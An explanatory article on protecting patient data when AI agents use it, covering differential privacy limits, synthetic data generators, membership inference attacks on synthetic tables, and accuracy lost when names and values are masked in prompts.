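Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent's answers are already noisy in a sense. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, work out when this randomness satisfies the definition. A model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A setting known as temperature controls how evenly it spreads these probabilities. If changing one record can shift any score by at most Δ, a message of L tokens at temperature T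 has a total loss of:

ε ≤ 2 · Δ · L / T

For example, a 200-token message at temperature 1 has a loss of at most 4 if Δ is 0.01, and at most 400 if Δ is 1. A longer message can reveal more. A higher temperature reveals less but makes the text worse. At temperature 0, the formula gives no limit.

This theoretical result assumes a limit on Δ that nothing in an ordinary agent enforces. If Clara's row is in the context and someone asks for her diagnosis, the score of "depression" may depend almost entirely on that row. The clinic should therefore add noise before the data reaches the model rather than rely on random wording.

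### Which questions an agent can still ask

Differential privacy rules out reliable answers about a single record. Suppose an agent asks for the birth date in the row where the job stopped, and there are N possible dates. If the database gives the right date with probability p whatever that date is, the definition with δ = 0 requires it to give each wrong date with probability at least p · e^(−ε). All these probabilities can add up to at most 1, so:

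p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1)

With about 39,000 possible birth dates and ε = 1, the answer can be right at most once in 14,000 attempts. At ε = 15, it could be right almost 99% of the time, but Clara would have almost no protection. This limit applies to every way of adding noise, so fixing a bug that depends on one record requires another method.

The table gives examples for the clinic with 10,000 patients, using ε = 1 for each question. The figures are invented, except for the leap-day count.

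| Question | True answer | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients have depression? | 2,000 | Almost the exact number |
| How many of last night's 27 texts went to invalid phone numbers? | 14 | That something is clearly wrong |
| How many patients were born on 29 February? | 7 | That there are probably a few |
| How many birth dates lie in the future? | 1 | Very little, since the true answer could easily be 0 |
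| Which birth date is in the row where the job stopped? | 1996-02-29 | Practically nothing |

An agent can therefore still calculate averages and trends, compare large groups and raise alarms about widespread faults, but it can't search for a single fraudulent payment, a rare side effect or one corrupted row. Noise also affects small groups more. An error of 1.4 is negligible in a count of 2,000 patients but is 20% of a count of seven. Slides by a co-author of a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, list this uneven effect among the hazards of differential privacy because it can create or amplify systemic bias.

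Regular monitoring can cause less privacy loss than the number of queries suggests. Each patient gets one reminder a year, so changing one patient's record affects the counts of invalid numbers on at most two nights. A year of nightly counts at ε = 1 each therefore has a total privacy loss of at most ε = 2 per patient, not 365.

However, the clinic has to work out the sensitivity of each statistic carefully. Clara's birth date alone stops the job and leaves everyone below her without a text, so changing her record could change the count of patients who got no reminder by 27. Noise designed for a sensitivity of 1 would not protect her. Even reporting the crash without noise could tell someone who knows about the bug that the clinic has a patient born on 29 February.

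### Checking a vendor's claim

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) helps organizations assess claims about differential privacy. NIST gives the example of a vendor promising that its differentially private software makes re-identification impossible. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each level depends on those below it. The value of ε is at the top, and security and access control are near the base.

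The clinic should first ask whether ε applies to each row or to each patient. In a table of appointments, a guarantee for each row protects only a single visit. If Clara has 50 visits and the ε per row is 0.1, her total could reach 5. The clinic also needs to know whether the stated ε covers one query or all queries by all agents over the whole life of the data. An ε of 0.1 per query sounds strict, but over 400 queries the total could reach 40.

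Faulty software can break the privacy guarantee. Research from 2012 showed that a simple implementation of the Laplace mechanism can reveal the exact answer through the last digits of the noisy one, because computers store decimal numbers with limited precision. Using a well-tested library is safer than having an agent write the noise function.

Differential privacy limits only what the answers reveal, so someone who breaks into the clinic's server gets the exact records whatever the value of ε.

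## How is synthetic data made, and can it reveal the people behind it?

Noisy statistics give an agent numbers but no records, so it can't use them to run the clinic's reminder job or test a code change. Synthetic data gives it artificial records in the same format as the real ones. A generator can make these from rules or a table description, without using any patient's data. It can also fit a model to the real records and sample new ones from that model, but these may still reveal something about the people in the original table.

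### Records made from a description

For the clinic's patient table, a programmer could write a script that picks a random birth date, a postcode starting with 40, a diagnosis from a standard list and a phone number in the right format. Language models can make such records more realistic. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o only the names, types and permitted ranges of a table's columns. In one method, the model wrote the records directly. In the other, it proposed which columns influence which others and turned this into a program that generates records. Neither method uses any privacy budget, because neither involves sensitive records.

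The researchers wanted to use such data to prepare differentially private software. Classifiers trained first on the artificial records, and then privately on the real ones, performed substantially better than those without this preparation, especially when there were few real records. The artificial records were less helpful for choosing a private generator's settings.

A language model can invent a table of patients for a plausible clinic, but it has no data about the real one. If an agent counts the patients with depression in that table, the result reflects the model's estimate for clinics in general.

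The description must still be free of patient data. For example, if its range for birth dates starts with the oldest patient's actual birth date, the synthetic table can repeat that date.

### How a generator learns from real records

A fitted generator estimates how often each combination of values occurs, then draws new records from that estimate. The simplest generator tested in *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) draws each column separately. For the clinic, it would produce about the right shares of patients with hypertension and patients born in the 1960s, but it would lose the connection between age and hypertension.

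Graphical models keep some of these connections. They use marginals, which are tables of counts for one column or a few columns together, such as patients by birth decade and diagnosis. A Bayesian network, a common type of graphical model, works as follows:

1. The software finds columns that are closely related, such as birth decade and diagnosis.
2. It counts the patients with each combination of values. A differentially private version adds noise to these counts.
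3. It turns the counts into probabilities and draws each new record one column at a time.

For three of the clinic's columns, the model might be:

P(decade, postcode, diagnosis) = P(decade) · P(postcode | decade) · P(diagnosis | decade)

The vertical bar means "given". This model reproduces how diagnoses vary with age. But if asthma is more common in one postcode for reasons unrelated to age, the synthetic table won't show it.

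A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into patient records, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those records from real ones. Training continues until the artificial records are hard to tell from real ones. The generator never receives a real record, but it can still learn to imitate one from the discriminator's feedback. CTGAN, a widely used version for tables, also trains more often on uncommon categories so that the generator learns them. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild the record from them. It makes new records by applying the rebuilding step to random numbers.

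To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real records in small steps, and a network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new patient record, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. TabDDPM, the first diffusion model developed specifically for tables, uses one kind of noise for numbers and another for categories.

An autoregressive model fills in a record column by column, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, describe such a model from their employer, the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI. It first splits dates into parts such as year, month and day, and numbers into ranges or single digits. It then learns the probability of each part given the parts before it:

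p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

For a clinic record, the model might draw the birth year 1964, then a month, a postcode common for people of that age, and a diagnosis that fits all of these. Training shuffles the order of the columns, so a user can later set the values of any columns and have the model fill in the rest.

Some generators are language models that read each row as a line of text and write new rows in the same way. This exposes the real records to the language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, propose a system called TabSSD in which the language model writes the generator instead:

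1. Software on the data holder's computer builds decision trees that predict each column from the others.
2. The language model receives a summary of these trees, including which columns predict which and how well, but no records and no original column names.
3. It writes ten candidate Python programs.
4. The programs run locally on the real data. The software discards those that are too slow or score badly on a measure of re-identification risk, then keeps the one with the smallest statistical error.

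On 12 datasets, TabSSD had the best average rank among ten methods across six measures of accuracy and privacy. People can also read and edit its programs. But the chosen program is still fitted to real records, so its output can reveal them even though the language model never saw those records. The researchers did not test the output with membership inference.

### Linked tables and rare values

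The clinic's appointments table refers to patients by number. If a generator creates the two tables separately, a synthetic 25-year-old might get the visits of an 80-year-old, or an appointment might belong to no patient. Generators for linked tables create the patients first and then appointments that suit them. ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model, does this by grouping related records into clusters and generating rows to match each cluster.

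Rare values can disappear because a generator never learns them or because it removes them on purpose. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (Fantino, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) found that a variational autoencoder left out sparsely populated parts of the data. TabularARGN, by contrast, can deliberately replace any category that appears fewer than five to eight times with a placeholder or a more common value, and it moves extreme numbers and dates closer to the rest. In one table of 10,000 loans, almost 98% of the job titles appeared fewer than eight times, so this protection would erase nearly all of them.

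In the clinic, such a rule would remove a disease that only three patients have and change the birth dates of the oldest patients. An agent could still study common illnesses but would never find a rare side effect, and the synthetic data may also lack the value that triggers a bug. If the generator reproduces a value that only one patient has, the output may reveal that this patient was in the real table.

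### The membership game

Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the data from which something was made. Researchers define it as a game, which the clinic could play with Clara Weiss's record:

1. The clinic tosses a coin. On heads, it fits the generator to a table that includes Clara. On tails, it replaces her with another patient first.
2. It generates a synthetic table.
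3. The attacker, who has the synthetic table and a copy of Clara's record, guesses whether she was in the real one.

Studies usually report an attack's AUC, the probability that it rates a member above a non-member. Blind guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect attack scores 1.

In the strongest attacks, the attacker first collects records of similar people and uses them to fit hundreds of practice generators, called shadow models, half with Clara's record and half without. The attacker then trains a classifier on the resulting tables to detect the difference her record makes.

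The game is the usual test partly because membership can itself be sensitive. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurer that checks whether an applicant was in the data behind a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset, which would reveal that the applicant has had cancer. Membership inference also sets an upper limit on worse attacks, because if nobody can tell whether Clara's record influenced the synthetic table, nobody can use that influence to recover her diagnosis.

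But a successful attack doesn't always disclose anything important. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram presents a panel of privacy experts' 2025 recommendations. The attack is usually described as revealing that someone from the general population is in an HIV dataset, and therefore has HIV. But the usual test picks targets only from people with HIV, so the attacker would already know the sensitive fact. The panel recommends measuring membership risk only when the attacker would learn something new. For the clinic, an extract containing only patients with depression carries more risk than the full patient table.

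An attacker who knows that Daniel Lindqvist is a patient may also try to infer his diagnosis. Some of these guesses will be right simply because hypertension is common at his age, so the panel advises measuring how much more accurate guesses are for people in the data than for people who weren't in it. Only that difference counts as a leak from patients' records.

### Why distance to real records misleads

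Since the strongest attacks take a lot of computing, companies and researchers often use a simpler test called distance to the closest record. For every synthetic row, software finds the most similar real row used in fitting the generator. It then does the same for real rows held back from the fitting. The synthetic table passes if its rows are no closer to the original data than the held-back rows are. Common versions compare the closest 5% of rows in each set.

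Yao and colleagues evaluated the distance test on more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, which they made from three kinds of personal data with three generators: one that draws each column separately, a Bayesian network and CTGAN. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the distance test and two related tests. They then attacked the 100 most unusual records in each combination, using 1,000 shadow models per record. In most combinations, the attacks reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of these records, and for some records the AUC was above 0.8. For the Bayesian network on census data, 12% of the datasets failed the tests, but attacks worked just as well on those that passed.

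The distance test can miss synthetic records that reveal who was in the training data. In the Adult dataset, a table of US census records from 1994, only one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. CTGAN produced at least one synthetic record with that value in 92% of cases when this person was in the training data, and never when the person was absent. Anyone who saw the value could therefore tell that the person had been in the data. But the synthetic records with that value differed from the real person's record in most other columns, so the distance test didn't flag them.

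The same could happen to a clinic patient with a unique diagnosis. The synthetic table might list the disease for an invented patient with a different birth date, postcode and phone number. That row would be far from the real patient's, but it would still reveal that the clinic treats somebody with the disease.

The test can also raise false alarms. Fantino and colleagues found a generator that scored badly on two similar measures even though attacks on it mostly failed, probably because its records covered only part of the data. Pilgram's panel recommends against using similarity alone to report privacy, partly because a synthetic record that resembles many patients doesn't identify any of them. A distance test can still detect a generator that mostly copies its input, but passing it is weak evidence of privacy.

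### How often attacks succeed

In 2022 Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso published what Yao and colleagues call the first systematic evaluation of membership inference on synthetic tables. They found that unusual records were especially vulnerable, and that attacks worked better on higher-quality synthetic data.

More recent results depend heavily on the generator. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) fitted generators to 1,000 records from the Adult dataset and attacked the most unusual record and a typical one. Each attack required fitting a generator 1,200 times. The table gives the average AUC.

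| Generator | Method | Most unusual record | Typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | Bayesian network | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SynthPop | Autoregressive | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Aindo | Proprietary | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ARF | Random forests | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| CTGAN | Adversarial network | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | Bayesian network with very little noise | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | Bayesian network with more noise | 0.51 | 0.50 |

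All three researchers work at Aindo, whose generator is in the table. They ran the attacks on it only once because of the cost. They found that every generator without a significant privacy risk produced poor data. But some generators offered a better balance of privacy and quality than adding noise directly to records, which contradicts Stadler and her colleagues.

ReMIA requires fitting the generator only twice, instead of 1,200 times. The data holder splits the real records into two halves and makes a synthetic table from each. A classifier learns to tell the two tables apart, and the test measures how well it can then assign each real record to the correct half. ReMIA detected some risk in 24 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, while a distance test did so in three. However, its scores had almost no correlation with the results of the strongest attack on the most unusual records,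 so a good score doesn't mean that the people in those records are safe.

A clinic also can't rely on one attack to test its synthetic data. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets, with five runs of each combination. No attack had the highest AUC in more than 16.2% of the runs. On an example dataset, many pairs of attacks gave different results for about 20% to 40% of the records. A random combination of attacks beat a random single attack on 90.6% of the synthetic datasets. The comparison shows that a dataset can resist one attack and still be open to another, though it ranks the attacks and doesn't measure how much the generators leaked.

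*Synth-MIA* recommends that data holders run many attacks and report the worst result. Its software includes 13 attacks. In its tests on 48 datasets, better synthetic data again leaked more.

### Leaks across several tables

Most of these tests treat each row as a separate person, but a patient's data is usually spread over several tables. Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, shows that testing only single-table attacks systematically underestimates what linked tables reveal about a person. Each of Clara's appointments may look ordinary, because many patients come in on a Tuesday, but few other patients share her age, diagnosis and sequence of visits.

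The attack described in *Finding Connections* (2026) therefore treats each person as a network of connected records. A neural network condenses each patient's row and all the linked appointments into a list of numbers, and the attack compares these lists between real and synthetic patients. It needs no access to the generator, and it consistently outperformed single-table attacks, especially when the attacker could tolerate only a few false alarms. According to Ward, the two generators that reproduced linked tables most accurately, ClavaDDPM and RelDiff, also leaked substantially, while a third, less accurate generator leaked less.

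Language models that write records as text can memorize sequences of digits, which attacks based on distances between records aren't designed to find. Ward's attack on such sequences identified almost perfectly which records were in the training data of some leading generators. The clinic's phone numbers and postcodes are this kind of data, so it should replace phone numbers with random ones instead of having a language model learn them.

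### Why some studies find little risk

Fantino and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They tested four generators on census, criminal justice and credit data, using 30 training and test splits of each dataset. Four kinds of attack stayed below an AUC of 0.6 against CTGAN, the related network CTAB-GAN+ and a variational autoencoder. Only Mixup, a simple method that blends pairs of real records, was clearly vulnerable, with AUCs of up to 0.8. Data from CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ lost some usefulness, most noticeably for the credit dataset, but the researchers consider both generators promising for sensitive data.

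Sidorenko and Tiwald also report encouraging results for TabularARGN. From a sample of 1,000 Adult records, they attacked two of the most unusual, using 1,000 shadow models. The best attack had an AUC of 0.635, which fell to about 0.50 when the generator replaced rare values and limited extreme ones. This is a strong test of those two records, but it doesn't show that the other 998 were safe.

The studies disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Fantino and colleagues left out shadow models because they require too much computation. Their attackers saw only the synthetic data, except in one attack that also used a tenth of the real training records. Ward found similarly modest scores for attackers who have the synthetic table and some comparable real data but don't know the generator. His strongest general attack had a median AUC of only 0.594,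 even across its top 100 runs. Yao and colleagues, like Scassola and colleagues, instead tested attackers who knew which generator they faced and could practice on it.

Ward, Yang and colleagues argue that the weaker attacker is more realistic, because a data holder can keep the generator's name secret. This argument may hold for a hospital that publishes a table, but it is less convincing inside a company, where an agent may be able to read the code that made the synthetic data, and an employee may know the software and have similar records to practice an attack on.

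Studies also differ in whose risk they measure. If attacks reach an AUC of 0.9 on 50 of 1,000 patients and 0.5 on everyone else, the average is 0.52, which looks harmless. Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records in one Adult sample, with the Bayesian network as the generator. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54, so the risk was not limited to a few extreme cases.

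Pilgram's panel recommends measuring how well attackers can infer attributes across all records instead of a preselected "vulnerable" group. This gives a fairer picture of the whole dataset, but a low average doesn't protect a patient whose record is easy to recognize, so the clinic should look at the full range of scores and decide whether it could accept the worst one. Pilgram's laboratory, which El Emam leads, has a spin-off company that sells such risk assessments.

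### Generators with differential privacy

A data holder can apply differential privacy when fitting the generator. PrivBayes adds noise to the marginals of a Bayesian network. For neural networks, the training software usually limits how much any one record can change the network and adds noise to each update. In both cases, the total ε limits how much one patient's record can change the probability of any resulting generator.

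With δ = 0, this limits how often any attacker can guess correctly in the membership game to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), regardless of what they know or how many shadow models they fit. The limit is 73% for ε = 1 and above 99.99% for ε = 10, so at ε = 10 the guarantee alone ensures almost no protection.

The guarantee would also have prevented the leak of "Holland-Netherlands". With the person in the data, 8% of CTGAN's synthetic datasets lacked this value. Under ε = 1, at most 8% × e, or about 22%, could lack it with the person removed, so at least 78% would have to include it. A generator with this guarantee could include the value by chance nearly as often without the person, or almost always leave it out, but the value's appearance couldn't reliably reveal that the person was in the data.

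Synthetic data also represents rare cases poorly, for the same reason. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients and fits a Bayesian network from ten marginals with a total ε of 1. If it divides the budget evenly and uses Laplace noise, each count has an error of about 28. The roughly 2,000 patients with depression remain clearly visible, but a disease with seven patients may vanish or appear to have 40. Noise can also create groups that don't exist, such as patients in a postcode where the clinic has none.

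Tests confirm that differential privacy protects against attacks but makes the data less useful. In Sidorenko and Tiwald's experiment, ε = 1 reduced every attack to an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52. When Fantino and colleagues briefly tried strict privacy budgets on adversarial networks, attacks fell almost to chance, but the data became much less useful. They left differential privacy out of their main study, arguing that it would add little protection to generators that already resisted their attacks. That argument doesn't hold for an attacker with shadow models.

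Actual leakage can be far below the maximum the guarantee allows. At ε = 10, attacks on PrivBayes did hardly better than chance, although the guarantee would have allowed almost perfect guessing. At ε = 1,000, they reached 0.80 on the most unusual record. Pilgram's panel therefore considers ε an inadequate measure of risk unless it is close to zero, and recommends testing differentially private data like any other synthetic data. *Synth-MIA* reports that PATEGAN, an adversarial network designed to be differentially private, can fail such tests. For linked tables, *Finding Connections* lists generators whose guarantee covers a person's entire history as future work.

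### Why an agent can query the result without limit

A differentially private generator uses its privacy budget only once, during fitting, unlike a system that answers questions with noisy statistics. Everything after that is post-processing, which uses no more of the budget. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that this includes drawing any number of new records and training other models on them.

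An agent can therefore run thousands of queries on the synthetic table, retry failed ones and share the results with other agents. Nobody has to track how much of the privacy budget each query uses, which makes this approach attractive for agents whose questions are hard to predict. But refitting to the real records uses more of the budget each time, so monthly refreshes at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 12 in a year.

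Unlimited queries don't make the answers more accurate. If the noise has made asthma look too common, it will be too common in every table the generator produces, and drawing a million rows won't correct the error. The agent also gets no warning, because a count of 1,964 patients with depression looks exact, whereas a query system with noisy answers can report the likely error. The clinic should tell the agent which relationships the generator was designed to preserve and have someone check important findings against the real data.

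### Why a generator exposes more than a table

Early synthetic data products usually made one table and discarded the generator, according to Ganev and De Cristofaro. Many newer ones let customers use the generator to produce unlimited records or records of a particular kind. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that a privacy assessment must then cover everything the generator can reveal, not just one sample table.

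Suppose the clinic's agent has a tool that generates patients on request. An attacker who controls the agent could ask for 10,000 patients who were born on 29 February 1996 and live in postcode 40219. If the generator has memorized Clara's record, nearly all of the generated patients may have depression. A single synthetic table might contain no patient who matches this description, so the attacker would have nothing to count. Repeated requests would also let the attacker estimate the generator's probabilities more precisely than any one sample would.

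An attacker with the generator's internal files can identify even more members. Yao and colleagues tested attacks on diffusion models with and without this access, using datasets that had all passed the distance test. They counted how many members an attack could identify without misclassifying a single non-member as a member. Using only generated data, the attack found more than 5% of members in most of the datasets. With access to the model's internals, it found more than 20% in all ten TabDDPM datasets and in over half of the ClavaDDPM ones.

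The distance test can itself leak information. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that companies show customers the scores for each new synthetic dataset, and that the software calculates these scores from the real records without adding noise. In earlier work, the two researchers reconstructed entire training records by repeatedly generating datasets and using such scores. Differentially private fitting doesn't protect the scores, and adding noise to them would use more of the privacy budget every time the customer generates a table.

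Unless the clinic has trained its generator with a small ε, it should produce one table, test it with several attacks, and give the agent only that table. The generator, its internal files and the test scores should stay where the agent can't read them.

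## How much accuracy does an agent lose when names and values are hidden?

An agent loses accuracy only where its task depends on the hidden names and values. The clinic's agent can count patients with depression just as well if every name is a token, but it can't find the patients who live near a new branch if the postcodes are tokens too. In tests of language models, placeholders lowered accuracy by a few percentage points on most reading tasks, about 20 points on hard database questions, and roughly 20 to 30 points on some tasks with many steps.

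### Which masks break which operations

| What the agent has to do | Works with | Fails with |
|---|---|---|
| Join patients to their appointments | The same token for a patient in both tables | Blanks, or a new token in each table |
| Count patients per diagnosis | One token per diagnosis | Blanks |
| Sort patients by age | Birth years, which give a rough order | Random tokens |
| Calculate the days between two visits | Dates that all move by the same number of days | Tokens, or months without days |
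| Judge whether a drug suits a patient | The real diagnosis, or a broader true one | Tokens, or a false diagnosis |

The last row involves knowledge from outside the table. If "diabetes" becomes D-2, the model can't use what it knows about diabetes. Replacing it with a different disease is worse, because the agent will confidently answer about the wrong one.

Realistic false values also cause errors in arithmetic. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. A model given only the placeholders BALANCE and RENT can't subtract them, so it calls a subtraction tool. Software on Alice's device fills in the real amounts and gets $234. A model given the false amounts $1,500 and $980 subtracts them directly and answers $520. The software can't correct this because its replacement table lists only the original amounts, not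 their difference.

### Small losses on most reading tasks

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks covering science, medicine, translation and other subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once with numbered placeholders. For example, "London" became LOC-1 wherever it appeared in a text, and "Berlin" became LOC-2. The researchers put the original words back into the answers before scoring them.

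| Model | Average score, original text | Average score, placeholders | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.9 | 63.0 | 6.9 | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 57.7 | 6.8 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50.0 | 45.7 | 4.3 | 8.5% |
| Teuken-7B | 28.3 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 8.0% |

More than half of each model's loss came from one benchmark, RGB, in which the model must find the answer in retrieved documents that include irrelevant material. RGB scores fell by 22 to 47 points. Without RGB, four of the models lost 4% to 5% of their score, and Teuken-7B lost about 1%.

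The difference depended on how the task used the masked words, not on how many there were. Texts in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, contain almost as many names and other entities as those in RGB, yet no model lost more than three points on MuSR. Across the benchmarks, there was no statistically significant correlation between the number of entities and the loss.

Individual errors show how this happens. In a question about the cause of a solar eclipse, the masking software had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with LOC-1 and LOC-2, and the model chose the answer that LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2. In another question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but the model received placeholders instead of the amounts and concluded that the euro had fallen.

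Part of the measured loss comes from masking names and values that aren't personal data, such as the Sun or an exchange rate.

Placeholders improved the scores of four of the five models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. One model gained eight points. The researchers suspect that familiar names lead models to recall false associations.

Telling GPT-4o mini that its input was anonymized and that some context might be missing made no consistent difference, whether the notice was short or long.

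### Placeholders, blanks and invented values

Deußer and colleagues compared five masking styles with GPT-4o mini on three of the benchmarks. On MuSR, the model scored 70 with numbered placeholders, 58 with general labels such as "[CITY]", and 52 when a single marker replaced every masked item. Random strings and partly hidden words did about as well as numbered placeholders or slightly worse, except on RGB, where partly hidden words did badly. The better styles keep different people and places distinct. If Ana, Ben and Clara all become "[NAME]", an agent can't tell whose appointment a note is about.

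Researchers disagree on whether invented values work better than placeholders. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which replaces personal data with realistic values of the same type, reports scores of 94.9% for these substitutes and 81.6% for placeholders on a measure of similarity in meaning. But Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, found the opposite when an agent had to act. On 200 tasks, the agent's average helpfulness was 2.42 out of 3 with the original text, 2.10 to 2.25 with typed placeholders, and 1.69 with dummy values. The dummy values led the agent to act incorrectly. Both results are plausible because a message with a false phone number still reads well, but an agent that uses the number will reach the wrong person.

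Invented values can work when software reliably converts the answer back. *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about short documents. In one example, a small local model changed New Zealand to Australia and a pay gap of 4.2% to 5%. An outside model answered "5%", and the software converted that back to 4.2%.

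GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered over 99% of the original questions correctly. With invented values, 80% to 84% of answers were both hidden from the outside model and correct for the user. Most of the gap came from the local model failing to hide the relevant value. When it did hide the value, about 94% of the final answers were correct. The loss was much smaller than on RGB, but the documents were only about 300 words long and the models were newer, so the masking style may not explain the difference.

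When an agent has to pass a value to a tool, the format of the replacement also matters. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks that involved file paths and similar values. GPT-5.4 succeeded on all of them with the original text, on 2.5% with generic redaction, and on 20.5% with typed placeholders. It succeeded on 98% when the software hid the private parts of a path but kept its folder structure and file extension, as in "[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf". On another 160 tasks, which tested only whether a model picked the right file, the success rate was 92.5% with both this method and the original text.

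Restoration fails if the model changes a placeholder or makes one up. In the study by Deußer and colleagues, a model was asked which country in LOC-4 has the most Nobel laureates in science, and it answered with the invented placeholder "COUNTRY NAME". *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) therefore counts invented placeholders separately in its tests.

### Database questions without table or column names

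An organization may want to hide its table and column names as well as its values. Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSQL*, let a strong outside model write database queries without seeing either. Suppose someone at the clinic asks, "How many patients born before 1970 have hypertension?" The system would work as follows:

1. A small model on the clinic's own computer discards irrelevant tables and columns. It links "patients" to the patient table, "born" and "1970" to the birth dates, and "hypertension" to the diagnoses.
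2. Software replaces all of these with symbols. The question becomes "How many T1 C2 before V1 have V2?", with a note that V1 is a value of column C2 and V2 a value of column C4. The outside model also gets a table description with the same symbols and the real data types.
3. The outside model writes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM T1 WHERE C2 < 'V1' AND C4 = 'V2'` and checks it for errors.
4. The software puts the real names and values back.
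5. The local model sees the result of running the query and fixes remaining errors, for example by changing "1970" to "1970-01-01".

The test used 300 difficult questions from BIRD, a standard benchmark for database queries, with GPT-4.1 as the outside model and Qwen2.5-7B as the local one. The table shows how often the final query returned the correct result.

| Method | Correct results |
|---|---|
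| GPT-4.1 with nothing hidden | 75.66% |
| MaskSQL, hiding only people's names, occupations and places | 62.66% |
| MaskSQL, hiding all table names, column names and values | 55.66% |
| Best method that used only small local models | 50.66% |

Hiding everything thus lowered accuracy by 20 points, to only 15 questions out of 300 ahead of the best local method. Much of the difficulty probably comes from linking words to columns. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies this linking, along with assigning values to the right columns, as the dominant source of errors even when models can see the real names. MaskSQL leaves this work to the weaker model. The real names also have to be restored exactly. Accuracy fell to 34.33% when the small model, rather than a lookup table, restored them.

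Even under the full policy, MaskSQL hid only 61.36% of the sensitive words in the questions, so more than a third reached the outside model. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to guess the hidden words from context, it failed on 75.47% of them. With perfect masking, it would have failed on about 86%. A guess had to match exactly to count as correct, so "high blood pressure" for "hypertension" would count as a failure. The less strict policy was more accurate partly because the share of sensitive words it hid was about 27 percentage points lower.

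If a clinic's column names aren't secret, it can avoid much of this loss by sending the real names and hiding only the values. Designs that give a model a description of the table but no records take a similar approach.

### How little a prompt can reveal

Software can look for the details that a request needs instead of masking everything. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least revealing version of each prompt that still produced a good answer. Their software could keep a personal detail ("New York"), make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a placeholder ("[GEOLOCATION]").

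The search first tests each detail separately and keeps it unchanged if the answer fails both when the detail is removed and when it is made vaguer. It then removes as much of the rest as possible. If the answer is no longer good enough, the search restores detail one step at a time, trying the most private versions first, and stops at the first version that passes. For open-ended requests, a version passed if GPT-4o judged the new answer to be as good as the answer to the full prompt. For medical and legal multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

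The researchers ran the search with nine models on 533 prompts. The table gives results for four of the models on open-ended requests.

| Model | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 could do without 97.1% of the details and Qwen2.5-0.5B without 32.1%. Stronger models generally needed fewer details, though there were exceptions.

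The models were poor at predicting this minimum. When they had one attempt to choose what to keep, they mostly revealed more than GPT-5 needed. They tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them, even though their instructions explained that removal protects better.

The search can't protect a live request to an outside company, because it needs the answer to the full prompt for comparison. For a recurring task, such as writing appointment letters, the clinic could instead run the search on invented patients and apply the result to real patients.

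### Why stronger models seem to lose both more and less

Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models lose the most accuracy from masking, whereas Zhou and colleagues conclude that they tolerate it best. The two studies measured different things. Deußer and colleagues hid everything their software detected and measured how much accuracy fell, while Zhou and colleagues measured how much they could hide while keeping the answers good.

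Suppose a prompt contains ten personal details and the answer depends on one of them. The search hides the other nine, achieving 90% redaction with no loss of accuracy. Blanket masking hides all ten, so the model gets the answer wrong. Even GPT-5 needed 5.7% of the details left unchanged, and blanket masking would have hidden those too.

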